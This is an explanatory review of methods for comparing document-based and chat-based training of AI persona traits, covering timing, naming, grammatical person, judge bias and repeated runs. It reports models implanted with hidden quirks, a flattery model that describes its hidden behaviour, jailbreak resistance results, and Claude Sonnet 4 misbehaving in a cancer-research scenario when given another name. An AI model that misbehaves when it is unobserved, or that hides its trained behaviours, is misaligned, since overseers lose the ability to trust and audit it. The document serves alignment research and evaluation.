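Developers usually train on descriptions before they teach the model to act as an assistant, and on demonstrations during or after that stage. This order could favour descriptions, because early text can influence everything the model learns later, or demonstrations, because the model learned them most recently.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* holds the kind of text fixed and varies when the model is trained on it. The researchers wrote a constitution and had a language model comment on web documents in the voice of an assistant that follows it. They inserted these first-person reflections, which averaged 53 tokens, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on them only in the final phase, when the surrounding documents appeared for a second time. The repeated documents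 were excluded from the loss, so exactly the same tokens counted in the loss for both models. All the models then went through the same chat training.

The researchers ran the comparison at two scales. The figures show how far the model with reflections throughout was ahead of the model with late reflections:

| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
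|---|---|---|
| Choosing the safer option in moral dilemmas | about 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard questions about the constitution | about 7 points | 14 points |

Late reflections did no better than ordinary pretraining on the dilemmas, which the training never targeted. But they worked as well as early reflections, or slightly better, at making the model resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), perhaps because the model had seen them more recently. Timing can therefore change which training condition does better on a given test, though a small model may show little of this effect.

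The study doesn't reproduce the usual gap between descriptions and demonstrations, because both models were trained on the reflections before chat training. It also compares spreading the reflections out with concentrating them, so the advantage may come from exposure in many contexts rather than from early exposure. The models were also small and chose between prepared answers.

Chat training can hide the effects of earlier training. When the researchers replaced the persona's answers in the chat data with the data sets' original answers, the early reflections no longer gave an advantage on the moral dilemmas. A description arm that goes on to generic chat training may therefore look weak because nothing in the chats brings out the persona. In another test, some of what a model had read in pretraining still showed up in its chat replies. The researchers removed all chats that cited a particular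 article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without reflections never did.

Researchers could separate the effect of timing from that of format by training four models, using either documents or demonstrations, either before or after the general chat stage. AuditBench kept timing the same for both formats by training on a finished assistant, but developers seldom train on documents at that point.

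### Whose trait is it?

An article about Calder describes a named character as deferential. In a chat, the assistant itself gives the deferential replies, whether or not anyone names it. A test prompt that begins "You are Calder" therefore gives the model trained on articles a cue that the model trained on chats may not need. Omitting the name removes that cue and favours the model trained on chats.

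Document-trained models can treat the named character as something to write about. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 responses from AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models without telling them that they were PRISM-4. Of these, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its invented maker anyway. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, the flattery model cited the communication patterns of the PRISM-4 language model. In a sample of 300 such responses, 41% had no connection with the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact. A researcher who searches responses for the trait's name would count these as self-reports, although the model is talking about someone else.

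Traits learned in chat can depend on a name too. Most of Claude Sonnet 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, yet in the cancer-research scenario it misbehaved quite often when the AI was called Claude and much more often when the AI had another name. Kutasov and colleagues think the model took the scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and, without the name "Claude", fell back on how AIs tend to behave in fiction.

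They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of plainly fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by generic chat training, and misconduct fell significantly. The stories were meant to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave outside the Claude persona. So description training doesn't have to focus on one named assistant, and a study that uses only documents about one may understate how widely the method applies.

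Grammatical person may matter as well. In small-scale tests for *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models trained on third-person reflections did little better than models with ordinary pretraining on questions about the constitution, while those trained on first-person reflections did best. Demonstrations have an advantage here because first-person statements are normal in chats but rare in documents such as news articles. A document could share this advantage by quoting the assistant at length.

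The remedy is to use the same name in both data sets and to test every model under that name, under an unfamiliar name and with no name. It helps to report the results for each trait separately, because the effect of the name can differ between traits. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the models' resistance to jailbreaks collapsed when the assistant's turn had a different label, but their value choices barely changed.

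### Who writes, who judges and who gets more attempts

In many of these studies, models from one family write the training data and also judge the results. Suppose Claude writes Calder's deferential replies and another Claude model later decides whether Calder has deferred. The demonstration-trained model has learned to phrase deference the way Claude does, so the judge may recognise it more easily, while the document-trained model may defer in wording the judge is more likely to miss. This would bias the results in favour of demonstrations, but none of the comparisons described so far has measured how large the effect is.

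A second judge from another model family would reveal the problem, as would having people score a sample of replies without knowing which arm each came from. Szablewski and colleagues checked their judge against a set of reference responses. They also ran it on untrained models' responses to unrelated prompts, where it reported a quirk in 0.02% of responses, so false positives were rare. That check can't show whether a judge misses a trait more often in one arm.

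The effort put into each kind of training is harder to equalise than the wording. The Google DeepMind team spent many staff-weeks on midtraining before it worked, and would have reported that documents fail if it had stopped early. Kutasov and colleagues could have drawn the opposite conclusion if they had stopped at their first set of honeypot refusals. They describe going through many versions of a data set as one of the most important parts of their work. Comparing a well-developed recipe with a first attempt mostly measures how much further one has been developed than the other.

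Extra attempts also raise the best score by chance. Suppose both recipes produce scores with the same average and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 12 runs will beat the average by about 8 points, so a recipe given 12 runs will look clearly better than an equally good one given a single run. Testing the best run on new prompts removes luck in the measurement, and retraining it with a new random seed removes luck in the training run. If the 12 runs used different settings, however, some of the gain is real, and the comparison is fair only if both recipes get the same number of settings to try.

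Szablewski and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the amount of data separately for each training method until the quirk appeared about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all versions of a quirk came within 6 percentage points of a common reference, although the version trained on the baking documents fell slightly short. The quirk was still much easier to find with tools for inspecting a model's internals after some training methods than after others, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another.

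Models that showed the quirk equally often on one set of prompts could also differ on other prompts. Another language model, which was not told the quirk, could often guess from the document-trained submarine models' ordinary responses that they had something to do with submarines. The researchers therefore excluded those models from their main results as confounded.

Tests are also less informative near either end of their scale. If neither arm misbehaves in 100 trials, the true rates could still be 0.1% and 3%, a thirtyfold difference that the test can't detect. A model that scores near zero on one test may also misbehave elsewhere, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Tests of damage have the same weakness. The billion-parameter model in the quirk experiments answered 38.6% of general-knowledge questions correctly before any training, on a test where guessing gets 25%, so it had little knowledge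 to lose. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by running the untrained baseline and the prompted reference first, then keeping only the tests where the two scores are far apart and well away from both ends of the scale.
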